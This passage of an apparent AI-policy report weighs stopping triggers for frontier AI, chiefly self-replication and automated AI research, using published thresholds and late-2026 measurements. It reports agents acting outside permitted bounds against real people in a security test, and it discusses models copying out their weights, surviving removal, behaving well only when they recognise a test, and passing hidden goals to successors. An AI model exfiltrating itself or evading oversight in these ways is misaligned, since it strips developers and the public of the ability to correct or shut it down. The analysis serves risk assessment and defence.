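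### Would a model try?

All these tests measure ability, as Kinniment and colleagues said explicitly. When an agent refused a task, they replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to make a plan and let the agent continue. This was the right choice for their purpose, because anyone who stole the weights could train the model not to refuse.

A model that can replicate won't necessarily try to do so without being told. In its tests up to 2025, AISI found no evidence of a model trying this. During 2026, agents from several developers acted outside their permitted bounds, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security test in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. This shows that some agents will cross a boundary while pursuing a task, but not that they will try to preserve themselves. Breaking into a system also falls far short of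 installing a lasting copy there. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, which would have been much harder if copies had been running on other people's machines.

Testing cannot easily rule out an inclination to escape. A model may behave well because it recognises the test, or it may try to escape so rarely that a few hundred runs would miss it. Even a model without this inclination could spread if a person instructed it to.

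If a model clearly lacks the ability, its developer doesn't have to settle any of this. OpenAI's framework accepts a lack of autonomous ability as one possible argument that a model is safe. Once a model passes the replication tests, its developer can no longer use that argument and has to rely on the model's good behaviour or on containment.

### The case for stopping

A developer can correct or delete a model on its own servers, but it may never find all the copies on other people's servers. Kinniment and colleagues point out that such copies could buy more computing power, retrain themselves and possibly build better successors. Anyone judging the risk would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do over years. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, thinks the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could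 shut down a rogue AI.

The danger also exists before release, because a model that can access its own weights during training or internal testing could copy them out.

A hold would be another reason to worry about copies running outside human control, because only the developers would have agreed to stop. If the copies could improve themselves even slowly, they would gain on the developers for as long as the hold lasted. A hold would be much safer if it began before any such copies existed.

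### The case against

Making a copy does little harm by itself. Ordinary computer worms have spread without human help for decades, though an AI worm could work out how to run on a device that nobody had prepared it for. The damage depends on what the copies do next, such as fraud, blackmail or hacking. More copies can do more of this, but copying doesn't make a weak model more capable.

The computers that are easiest to take over are currently bad at running AI. In the Anthropic study, 15 cheap television boxes together ran a model with 26 billion parameters at 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. The researchers estimate that two million hijacked boxes would have about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 chips, a tiny amount for a frontier developer. Frontier models need far better hardware, whose owners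 are more likely to notice unauthorized use.

Defenders would also have some time. Zhou and Freeman expect copies on household devices to take days to double. If nobody removed any copies and they doubled every three days, one copy would become about 130,000 in just over seven weeks. Defenders would have to remove half of the copies every three days to stop the growth. That would be hard on household devices, which have no central point to switch off, but it should be easier in a company with a security team. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted by Futurism, compared many of Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" and thought the results might look far less alarming against even a medium level of monitoring.

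These are reasons to doubt that replication is dangerous yet, but all of them could weaken. Better algorithms let smaller computers run stronger models, and nobody seems to have measured how fast defenders could remove a population of copies trying to survive.

A hold would do little about the replicators closest to arriving. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026. They thought small models that spread their own weights would be possible soon after. Those are not frontier models, so their makers could keep improving them unless the agreement covered them too.

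### Replication as an early warning

A trigger could use either success in simplified tests or survival against real defences:

| Threshold | No lesser safeguard is enough | Danger exists before release | Sign comes early enough | Hard to game or redefine | Enough usable capability below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying in simplified tests | No: developers can guard closed weights, and a hold cannot recall open ones | Yes, if the model can reach its weights | No: GLM-5.2 has passed | Partly: outsiders can repeat the tests, but testers decide how much security to remove | Less than today's best models offer |
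| Surviving against real defences | Not shown: the speed of removal is unknown | Yes | Doubtful: the first proof may be a copy at large | No: nobody can safely run the full test | Unknown |

Testers cannot safely find out whether a model can survive on the open internet, because they would have to release it there, which is the accident they want to prevent. *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, an early attempt to define the danger level, acknowledges that its threshold "lacks legibility and reproducibility". Rivals would need both before they agreed to stop because of a test result.

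Replication therefore works better as an early warning than as the trigger for stopping. When a model completes the simplified sequence, its developer should have to show outside testers that the model cannot access its own weights or send them outside the developer's systems. Weights are very large files, so a strict limit on outgoing data would slow an escape even if other protections failed. Cloud companies should check who is renting large amounts of computing power, and governments should practice finding and removing copies by running drills on harmless software that spreads inside a closed network.

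Those rehearsals could also show when a warning is no longer enough. If copies spread faster than defenders could remove them, and a model of roughly frontier strength could run on common, poorly guarded hardware, developers should not train a stronger model until defenders could keep up with the spread.

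## Why do so many proposals choose the automation of AI research?

Researchers, campaigners and AI developers often focus on the automation of AI research when they discuss where to stop, although few have proposed an exact point. The main reason is that it may leave people too little time to respond. With enough time, people can usually respond to the other four abilities without stopping development, for example by filtering a model's answers, patching software or guarding the weights.

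### The argument, step by step

Developers already use AI models to write code, run experiments and, increasingly, pick the next experiment. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic estimate that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August with only high-level supervision.

Automating AI research could also make the research workforce much larger. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, while frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level model would cost no more to run than today's models, and it leaves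 no computers for paying customers. But even a small fraction of that workforce would be far larger than the present one.

These researchers would then improve the software they run on. A company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips need factories that take years to build. Each improvement would therefore speed up the search for the next one. When this feedback squeezes years of progress into months or less, people call it an intelligence explosion.

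Automating AI research would make all the other dangers arrive sooner, and defences might not keep up. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, writing on the Noahpinion blog in 2026, can't rule out jumps in capability as large as the one to Claude Mythos every week or even every day.

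There would also be less time to test models or agree on a stop. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does now, the 25 days OpenAI took to reach its conclusion about Astra would see 250 days of progress at today's pace. An eight-week laboratory trial would see a year and a half of progress, and a two-year treaty negotiation would see twenty years of it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that each new model would be a bigger jump from the last, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately dangerous models.

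Human oversight would weaken at the same time. People who no longer do the research have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong, and they gradually lose the skill to fix it. A model with goals of its own could pass them on to every model it helps to build. All of this could happen before the model is released, because the company that builds an AI researcher is its first user.

### Why a short lead or a stolen model would matter more

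Today a company that is three months ahead has a somewhat better product. If progress were ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Ord expects this to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who foresee this might threaten or attack it first.

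The public could fall behind too. According to Fist and Khan, companies already seem to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If AI progress sped up, the same delay would leave a much larger gap between what a company can do and what everyone else can.

Theft would also become more serious. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's description of the risk, which includes "the unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". Stealing a model that is good at AI research is worse than stealing one that is good at hacking, because the thief can use the research model to build better models without any of the original developer's safeguards. This would take a great many computers, so a state or a rival company is a more worrying thief than a criminal gang.

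### The mathematics of the feedback

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI does more research, but each further improvement is harder to find. Economists summarise the balance in a number called *r*, the returns to research effort.

Let *E* be all the research effort so far, and *S* the quality of the software. Suppose that software quality grows as a power of effort:

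*S* = *E*^*r*

Now let AI supply all the effort, on a fixed number of computers. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research per day, so the rate at which effort accumulates is proportional to *S*:

d*E*/d*t* = *k* × *E*^*r*

Under this equation, the time *E* takes to double is proportional to *E*^(1 − *r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.2, the multiplier is 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, and progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.7, the multiplier is 2^0.3, or about 1.23, and progress slows down. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

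The difference is small at first and then becomes very large. If the first doubling takes 12 months in each case, the later ones go as follows:

| Doubling of research effort | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Fifth | 6.9 months | 12 months | 27.6 months |
| Tenth | 3.4 months | 12 months | 78 months |
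| All ten together | 5.8 years | 10 years | 30.3 years |

The table starts every case at the same speed, but automation could also make the first doubling much shorter than with human researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) predicts a large jump in pace as soon as AI can do all the work, because there would be so many more researchers. So automation could still be harmful with an *r* below 1, since progress would jump to a faster pace before gradually slowing down.

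The formula can't hold forever. With *r* at 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, which is impossible. Ord identifies one limit, the "generation time" that each round of the loop takes. If this time can't fall below some fixed minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into a year, so progress can be extremely fast but never infinite. Frontier training runs can now take three months or more, although developers can also improve a model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch.

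Ord thinks a tenfold speed-up would already bring many of the dangers, even if progress never accelerated further. He also shows that we cannot tell from measurements over a limited period whether an explosion is under way, especially with measures of AI ability as noisy as today's. That is a reason to base a trigger on how much of the research AI can do, instead of waiting for proof of an explosion.

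### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software quality doubles every time accumulated effort doubles, *r* is 1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated it for three areas of AI research, using the number of people publishing papers as a stand-in for effort. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all in the accelerating range above 1. But the 90% ranges are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last is entirely above 1.

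Chan and colleagues work out what the central estimates would mean, using a slightly more general formula in which each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly how long better software now takes to double the efficiency of training. If nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 17 months of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

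The estimates of *r* could be too high or too low. They come from years when developers were also adding computing power very quickly, so some of the apparent improvement in software may have come from more computers, which would make the true *r* lower. Most of the estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which would make it higher. Nobody has seen research effort grow as fast as it would with millions of AI systems doing research, so the formula itself may fail.

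### Would computing power hold progress back?

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. If a company gets a thousand times as many researchers but no more computers, most of the researchers may have to wait for a machine.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research output and labour for one-third, doubling the number of researchers would raise output by only about 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). Ho and Whitfill find that adjusting for a computing share of this size cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1. Dividing their central estimates by three gives 0.4 to 0.6, so progress would slow down after the initial jump.

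Economists often use another formula, in which a shortage of computing power limits progress however many researchers there are. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how well researchers and computing power can replace each other, with more negative values meaning they do so less well. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that with ρ at −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. If researchers and computing power have equal weight, the maximum speed-up is 0.5^(1/ρ), which is 32 at −0.2 but only 2 at −1. The research group Epoch AI, which Forethought quotes, knew of no good estimate of ρ.

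In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer the title's question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of their model, and the answer depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because they would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion. If small experiments can predict what works in large models, computing power limits progress much less. Developers already make some such predictions, but nobody knows how far AI researchers could improve them. Ho and Whitfill propose settling part of the question by giving researchers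 randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they achieve.

This is a serious objection to the idea of an endless explosion, but a weaker one to stopping at this point. Even if the speedup were capped at 30 times, a year's progress would take about 12 days, which is too little time to test a model properly, let alone negotiate. Governments could ignore the danger only if the bottleneck were much tighter, with a cap closer to 2.

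Some sceptics doubt that AI research suits this kind of automation. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *State of play of AI progress* that AI has gone furthest beyond people when a system dealt with only one task, as AlphaGo did with the game of Go. Modern AI research is much messier and gives a model few clear signs of whether a change was an improvement. This may explain why progress doesn't look explosive yet. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities showed no recent speed-up, although Fist and Khan note that Anthropic's own data on its Mythos models suggest a faster trend. But many parts of AI research give clear feedback, such as how fast a program runs or how low a training error gets, and models are improving quickly at those parts.

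### Who has called for a limit, and in what words

The idea of limiting the automation of AI research predates the current models. In 2024, scientists meeting in Beijing put unapproved self-improvement in the same red line as replication. Several more groups took up the idea in 2026, including people at the companies that are automating AI research.

In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, Anthropic says it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The company expects that it would use this option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and it promises to help build the means of verification. It writes that a credible pause would have to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but it leaves all three open and so does not choose a stopping point.

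Critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reports that the call came days after the company confidentially filed to go public. He quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the call was genuine and saw "zero chance" of a slowdown. The doubt is reasonable, but self-improvement is also the only ability for which Anthropic's own policy still promises any delay, so outsiders can hold the company to at least a limited commitment.

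In an open letter that Fist and Khan quote, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies later asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages in support.

The warning by Chan and colleagues followed on 28 September. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. They want governments to consider limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given period, and ways to pause particular research workloads. They want to prepare now because "the window for action may close" once an intelligence explosion begins. They don't call for an immediate halt, and Olson (2026) notes in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence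 explosion"* that they regard the explosion as far from certain.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, went further on the same day. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) says countries should press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until research has made it safe, a demand he credits to Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief. Of these proposals, this comes closest to an immediate stop, but it would limit a practice rather than the models themselves, so a company could comply and still train a larger model with human researchers.

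Most of the calls don't specify a threshold that people can act on or who should respond when a system crosses it. The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, an $875,000 project at the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, is meant to work out both. When the Institute announced the project, it said there were "no agreed-upon signals" for when self-improving behaviour should trigger closer monitoring.

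These groups agree much more about the danger than about what should trigger action. Some want the ability to pause, others want limits on speed, and only Brakel asks for immediate limits. None specifies what level of automation would be too much.

### Objections to stopping here

**The same ability would speed up safety research.** AI that can improve models could also find better ways to control them. Anthropic's agents have outperformed two human researchers on one narrow safety problem, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. A stop would give up any stronger assistants that might follow, but people could keep using the existing ones and would have more time to check their work. Fist and Khan suggest moving computers and staff from the riskiest automated research to safety and practical uses of AI, so that limiting that research doesn't have to slow innovation in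 general.

**Automation is a matter of degree.** Programmers used software to write better software long before language models, and the line between a helpful tool and an AI researcher is hard to draw because the change is gradual. But the danger does not rise evenly with the share of work automated. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast if AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. The job goes twice as fast when half of the work is automated, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%.

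As Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, human review became the bottleneck. Most of the acceleration would therefore come when AI takes over the last few tasks that people still do. Stopping somewhat before that point would leave developers most of the convenience of AI assistance while avoiding most of the danger, though the exact line would be partly arbitrary. Fist and Khan think a concrete threshold might also help opponents compromise, since some of them disagree mainly about whether AI will ever reach it.

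**If one developer stops, its rivals gain.** A joint hold solves this problem only if nobody cheats, and a developer would gain more by cheating under this trigger than under any other, since a few months of secret work could put it years ahead. The cheater might not need a large training run, because AI systems still doing research during the hold could keep finding better algorithms to save for later.

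An agreement would therefore have to cover what developers do with their existing models as well as what they train. Inspectors would need to see how a company uses its computers for research. Stopping before models can do all of AI research would also help, because a cheater whose AI still depends on human researchers can't get very far ahead.

**A stop triggered by automated AI research could come too late to prevent misuse.** Astra had passed OpenAI's Critical line for hacking when the company still rated it below High in self-improvement. An agreement with automated research as its only trigger would have allowed the developers to build and release Astra. It would also allow a model that helps to design a new pathogen before it can do much AI research. Supporters of this trigger can reply that vetted access, filters and better security are the right answer to misuse, and that a trigger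 based on AI research protects the time needed to improve them. That reply works only if governments require those safeguards before the trigger is reached.

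## How far may AI research be automated before the stop?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published thresholds for the automation of AI research. Some are based on how much of a researcher's work a model can do, and others on how much faster AI improves as a result. The two kinds of measure gave different results at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. In September the company judged that its best model was well below its human researchers, yet by November outside assessors thought the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

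### The published thresholds

| Developer | Ability threshold | Speed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | AI capabilities improve twice as fast, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | None |
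| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" | A generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | A model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

OpenAI's thresholds may still change. Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), and it doesn't seem to have finished.

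The cost conditions matter because a model that does a researcher's job for a hundred times the salary would not give a company many more researchers. Anthropic allows five times the cost, which makes its threshold easier to reach than Google DeepMind's. But Anthropic's models would have to replace the entire research staff, while Google DeepMind's "any team" could mean one team or every team. A model might take over a team that speeds up training code years before it could replace one that chooses research directions.

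None of these thresholds would make all the leading developers stop together. OpenAI requires tighter security at High and halts its own development at Critical, but only until it has specified suitable safeguards. Google DeepMind requires safeguards before release and before risky internal use, but not before further development. It recommends RAND level 3 protection against theft for its speed threshold and level 4 for its ability threshold, and says the whole field would have to adopt level 4. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

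Anthropic's conditional promises to delay apply here. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI check the logs for security threats. It says earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter duties, might be sensible.

### What would it take to double the pace?

Anthropic explains its speed threshold with an example. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these gains are equivalent to using nine times as much computing power with the old algorithms. Doubling the pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

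If computing power still grows only threefold in a year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. At a threefold gain per year, that is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

Doubling researchers' productivity would fall well short of this:

| What changes | Gain from algorithms | Combined gain | Pace compared with an ordinary year |
|---|---|---|---|
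| Nothing | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Productivity doubles, but computing power limits experiments | 4 | 12 | 1.13 |
| Productivity doubles, and algorithms improve twice as fast | 9 | 27 | 1.5 |
| Progress reaches Anthropic's threshold | 27 | 81 | 2 |

If labour accounts for a third of research output, as in the second row, doubling labour makes algorithms improve only 26% faster. Researchers would then have to become 27 times as productive to reach the threshold.

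Anthropic's February 2026 wording could have meant either doubled productivity or doubled progress. In April the company clarified that it meant progress, and said the change did not significantly affect the policy's substance. The clarification may not have changed what Anthropic intended, but the table shows that the choice between productivity and progress would matter a great deal in an agreement between rivals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a further update to the research threshold.

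The amount of code a company writes is an even worse measure of progress. By Amdahl's law, even instant coding could at most double the output of researchers who spend half their time on other work. Thomas Kwa of METR makes a similar argument about Anthropic's coding figures, though some of his colleagues disagree. When code takes less effort to write, engineers may also try many more ideas that don't work.

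### How much progress does OpenAI's threshold allow?

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, calculates how late the Critical speed threshold would come. The threshold requires progress at five times the 2024 pace for "several months", which OpenAI doesn't define. If it means six months, that period would contain 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace. If it means three, it would contain 15.

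Progress made during the climb to that pace adds to the total. If the pace rises steadily from 1x to 5x, it averages 3x, so a two-month climb adds six months of progress. That brings the total to three years, which is about the critic's estimate. A six-month climb would bring it to four years. The critic also expects the pace to rise soon from 5x to 10x or 20x.

By comparison, six months at Anthropic's doubled pace bring as much progress as a year at the original pace. Anthropic can also act when it expects a doubling, before observing one.

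OpenAI's ability threshold is meant to give earlier warning, but the framework has no test for a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The critic thinks the threshold would come too late even with a test. That seems right, because a model that only equalled OpenAI's researchers could already do the work of a far larger staff.

The critic also doubts that anyone could measure the fivefold pace, since OpenAI doesn't say what counts as a generation. Even the best-measured trend is uncertain. The research group Epoch AI estimates that efficiency in the main stage of training doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range. The critic concludes that a fivefold acceleration might already be within the margin of error. This goes a little too far, since a fivefold change is larger than a threefold range, and one that lasted for months should be visible. Uncertainty of this size is a bigger problem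 for Anthropic, because a doubling of the pace could easily go unnoticed.

The system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for each of the company's main dangers except self-improvement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company has since let in assessors from METR and three other organisations to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This is a real improvement, but it doesn't give the assessors the power to decide whether a model has crossed the self-improvement threshold.

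### A time horizon of two months

The critic would replace OpenAI's threshold with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Development would halt when the horizon passed two months on METR's tests, and an independent body would decide when it had. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher without AI needs to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepts. The critic admits the exact number is somewhat arbitrary.

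In May the critic used a doubling time of about 3.5 months and hoped there were roughly two years left. The calculation is simple:

months left = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

Two months of full-time work is about 40 working days, or 320 hours. METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

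The current horizon depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents complete almost half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours, which implies a horizon of roughly three hours on that work. On software tasks that a computer can check, the best models often manage a day or more. The table shows how many months remain from different starting points, including a case in which progress is much faster than on METR's chart:

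| Current horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Every 3.5 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 27 months | 24 months | 13 months |
| 1 working day | 21 months | 19 months | 11 months |
| 1 working week | 12 months | 10.5 months | 6 months |

So the trigger could be anywhere from six months to more than two years away. An agreement would have to specify in advance which tasks count and whether "two months" means working time or clock time. Two months is about 320 hours of full-time work, or about 1,460 hours of clock time. At the slowest of these rates, the horizon would take almost nine months longer to reach 1,460 hours than 320.

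A time horizon gives useful advance warning. If it doubles every four months, it reaches one month of work four months before it reaches two months. Outsiders can also run the same tasks on every developer's models.

The main difficulty is that measuring long tasks takes a lot of working time. Three people each attempting 50 two-month tasks would need 25 years between them. METR's November update therefore includes tasks whose length people have only estimated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report both trends in the title of their paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

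A long time horizon also doesn't show that a model has good research judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training improves such judgements least, because no computer can quickly check them. A model might therefore exceed a two-month time horizon on coding tasks while people still had to choose what it worked on.

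### What the late-2026 measurements show

OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers have measured different parts of the change:

| Measurement | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October | 46% success on two-to-four-hour research tasks | How often agents finish tasks that staff give them, without help |
| Anthropic, August | Claude led 26% of research and development work | How much work AI directs under human supervision |
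| METR, October | About twice the earlier pace | How fast Anthropic's models improve, whatever the cause |

OpenAI's agents had a success rate of only 23% in March. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, shows that their performance was still uneven, with success on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the average success rate could fall if they became more confident and handed over harder ones.

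The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would be about $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. OpenAI presumably pays less than list prices, but it clearly treats the agents as more than a convenience.

In September OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The announcement came three days after OpenAI released Astra, which it rated below High in self-improvement. The two statements are compatible, since an intern is less useful than a mid-career engineer, but thresholds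 based on job titles leave a company a lot of discretion over whether a model meets them. OpenAI also expects overall progress to be slower than its figures for coding and experiments suggest, because research has other bottlenecks.

Anthropic's estimate of 26% is up from under 1% in February, though it relies on ratings by the company's own models. By Amdahl's law, automating 26% of research would make it only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect is probably larger, because AI also helps with the work that people lead.

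### Has any developer crossed its threshold?

None of the three companies seems to have declared that its models have crossed a threshold for automated research, but Anthropic is very close. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There, the company's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the figures in the private version.

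Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 followed in September. It rated the model well below the company's researchers and engineers and described the model's effect on the pace of research as in line with current trends, which was compatible with a pace already close to double.

METR then studied Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Brinsa notes that this estimate concerns well-specified tasks, so it may not apply to more open-ended parts of research.

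METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Shortly before METR published its assessment, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Her reading of the central estimate is reasonable, but the range starts at 1.3, which leaves Anthropic room to disagree. The dispute continued after the next release, when Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, criticised how Anthropic handled the question in its newest system card.

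Outsiders can't settle this question from public evidence. Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at released models sees one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes clear only with the unreleased models, which raised one estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. The precaution is sensible, but under a hold those developers would have to stop because of evidence they had not seen.

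### Speed or ability?

With a speed threshold, the danger can be detected only after it has begun, because progress has to be faster for a while before anyone can measure the difference. METR had about a year of data on the faster period, and its estimate still had a wide range. At double the old pace, that year contained two years of progress. Waiting for a more precise estimate would use up more of the time that the stop is meant to save.

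Testers can measure ability much earlier, before a company uses a new model in its research, but somebody has to judge whether the test resembles the actual research. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached its old threshold for entry-level research took more subjective assessments than it would like. It relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026), reviewing that month's risk report, found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

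METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it, and the autumn measurements support that objection. AI replacing the entire research staff is therefore too high a threshold for a hold, because the pace of progress can double while people still do much of the work.

The thresholds compare as follows on the tests for a stopping trigger:

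| Threshold | No lesser safeguard is enough | Danger exists before release | Sign comes early enough | Hard to game or redefine | Enough usable capability below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing all research staff | Probably: other safeguards might not keep up | Yes | No: the pace can double first | No: it depends on the company's judgement | Most, but at the greatest risk |
| Double the pace | Not shown: people still direct most of the work | Yes | Barely: Anthropic may have reached it | Partly: the number is clear, but the evidence is secret | About the level of late 2026 |
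| Five times the pace for months | Probably: oversight would have little time | Yes | No: years of progress come first | No: OpenAI leaves its main terms undefined | More, but only after the acceleration |
| Two-month time horizon | Not shown: long tasks don't prove research judgement | Yes | Yes, if the trend holds | Better: outsiders can run the tests, but long ones are costly | More than today |

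If the leading developers had already agreed to stop at Anthropic's doubling, the hold would start about now, according to METR's central estimate. Agreeing on OpenAI's Critical speed instead would let them keep building until AI was improving far faster than any outside assessor has yet had to measure.

An ability threshold well below the replacement of all research staff makes more sense for a hold. Outside assessors could choose unpublished research problems that take a skilled person several weeks, then give a model and a team of the company's researchers the same computing budget. The model would have to choose its own experiments and decide which results to pursue. Developers would stop when the assessors could no longer show that the model did clearly worse than the researchers.

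The assessors would still have to judge the quality of the research, and they might stop development too early if the test problems were easier than real work. But they could agree on the problems and the scoring before seeing the results, and test unreleased models without publishing the methods Anthropic wants to keep secret.

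## In what order do the triggers arrive, and what can AI do by then?

Models have passed four of Anthropic and OpenAI's written thresholds, or have come too close for the companies to rule it out. The first was for help with known biological weapons, followed by the High threshold for cyber attack, the Critical threshold for cyber attack and the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Models reached this point on all four within 18 months. Neither company seems to have declared that a model has passed the threshold for new biological weapons.

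### One scale for all the models

Comparing these moments requires a measure of general ability that covers models from different companies and years. Time horizons are one option, but the longest tasks are now very hard to measure. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that converts a model's index into an expected score. In its simplest form the curve is:

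expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(ECI − *d*)))

Here *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, the index at which a model gets half the marks, and *a* is the steepness of the curve. If *a* is 0.5, a model 4 points below *d* scores 12% and a model 4 points above *d* scores 88%. A steady rise in general ability can therefore look like a sudden leap on a single test.

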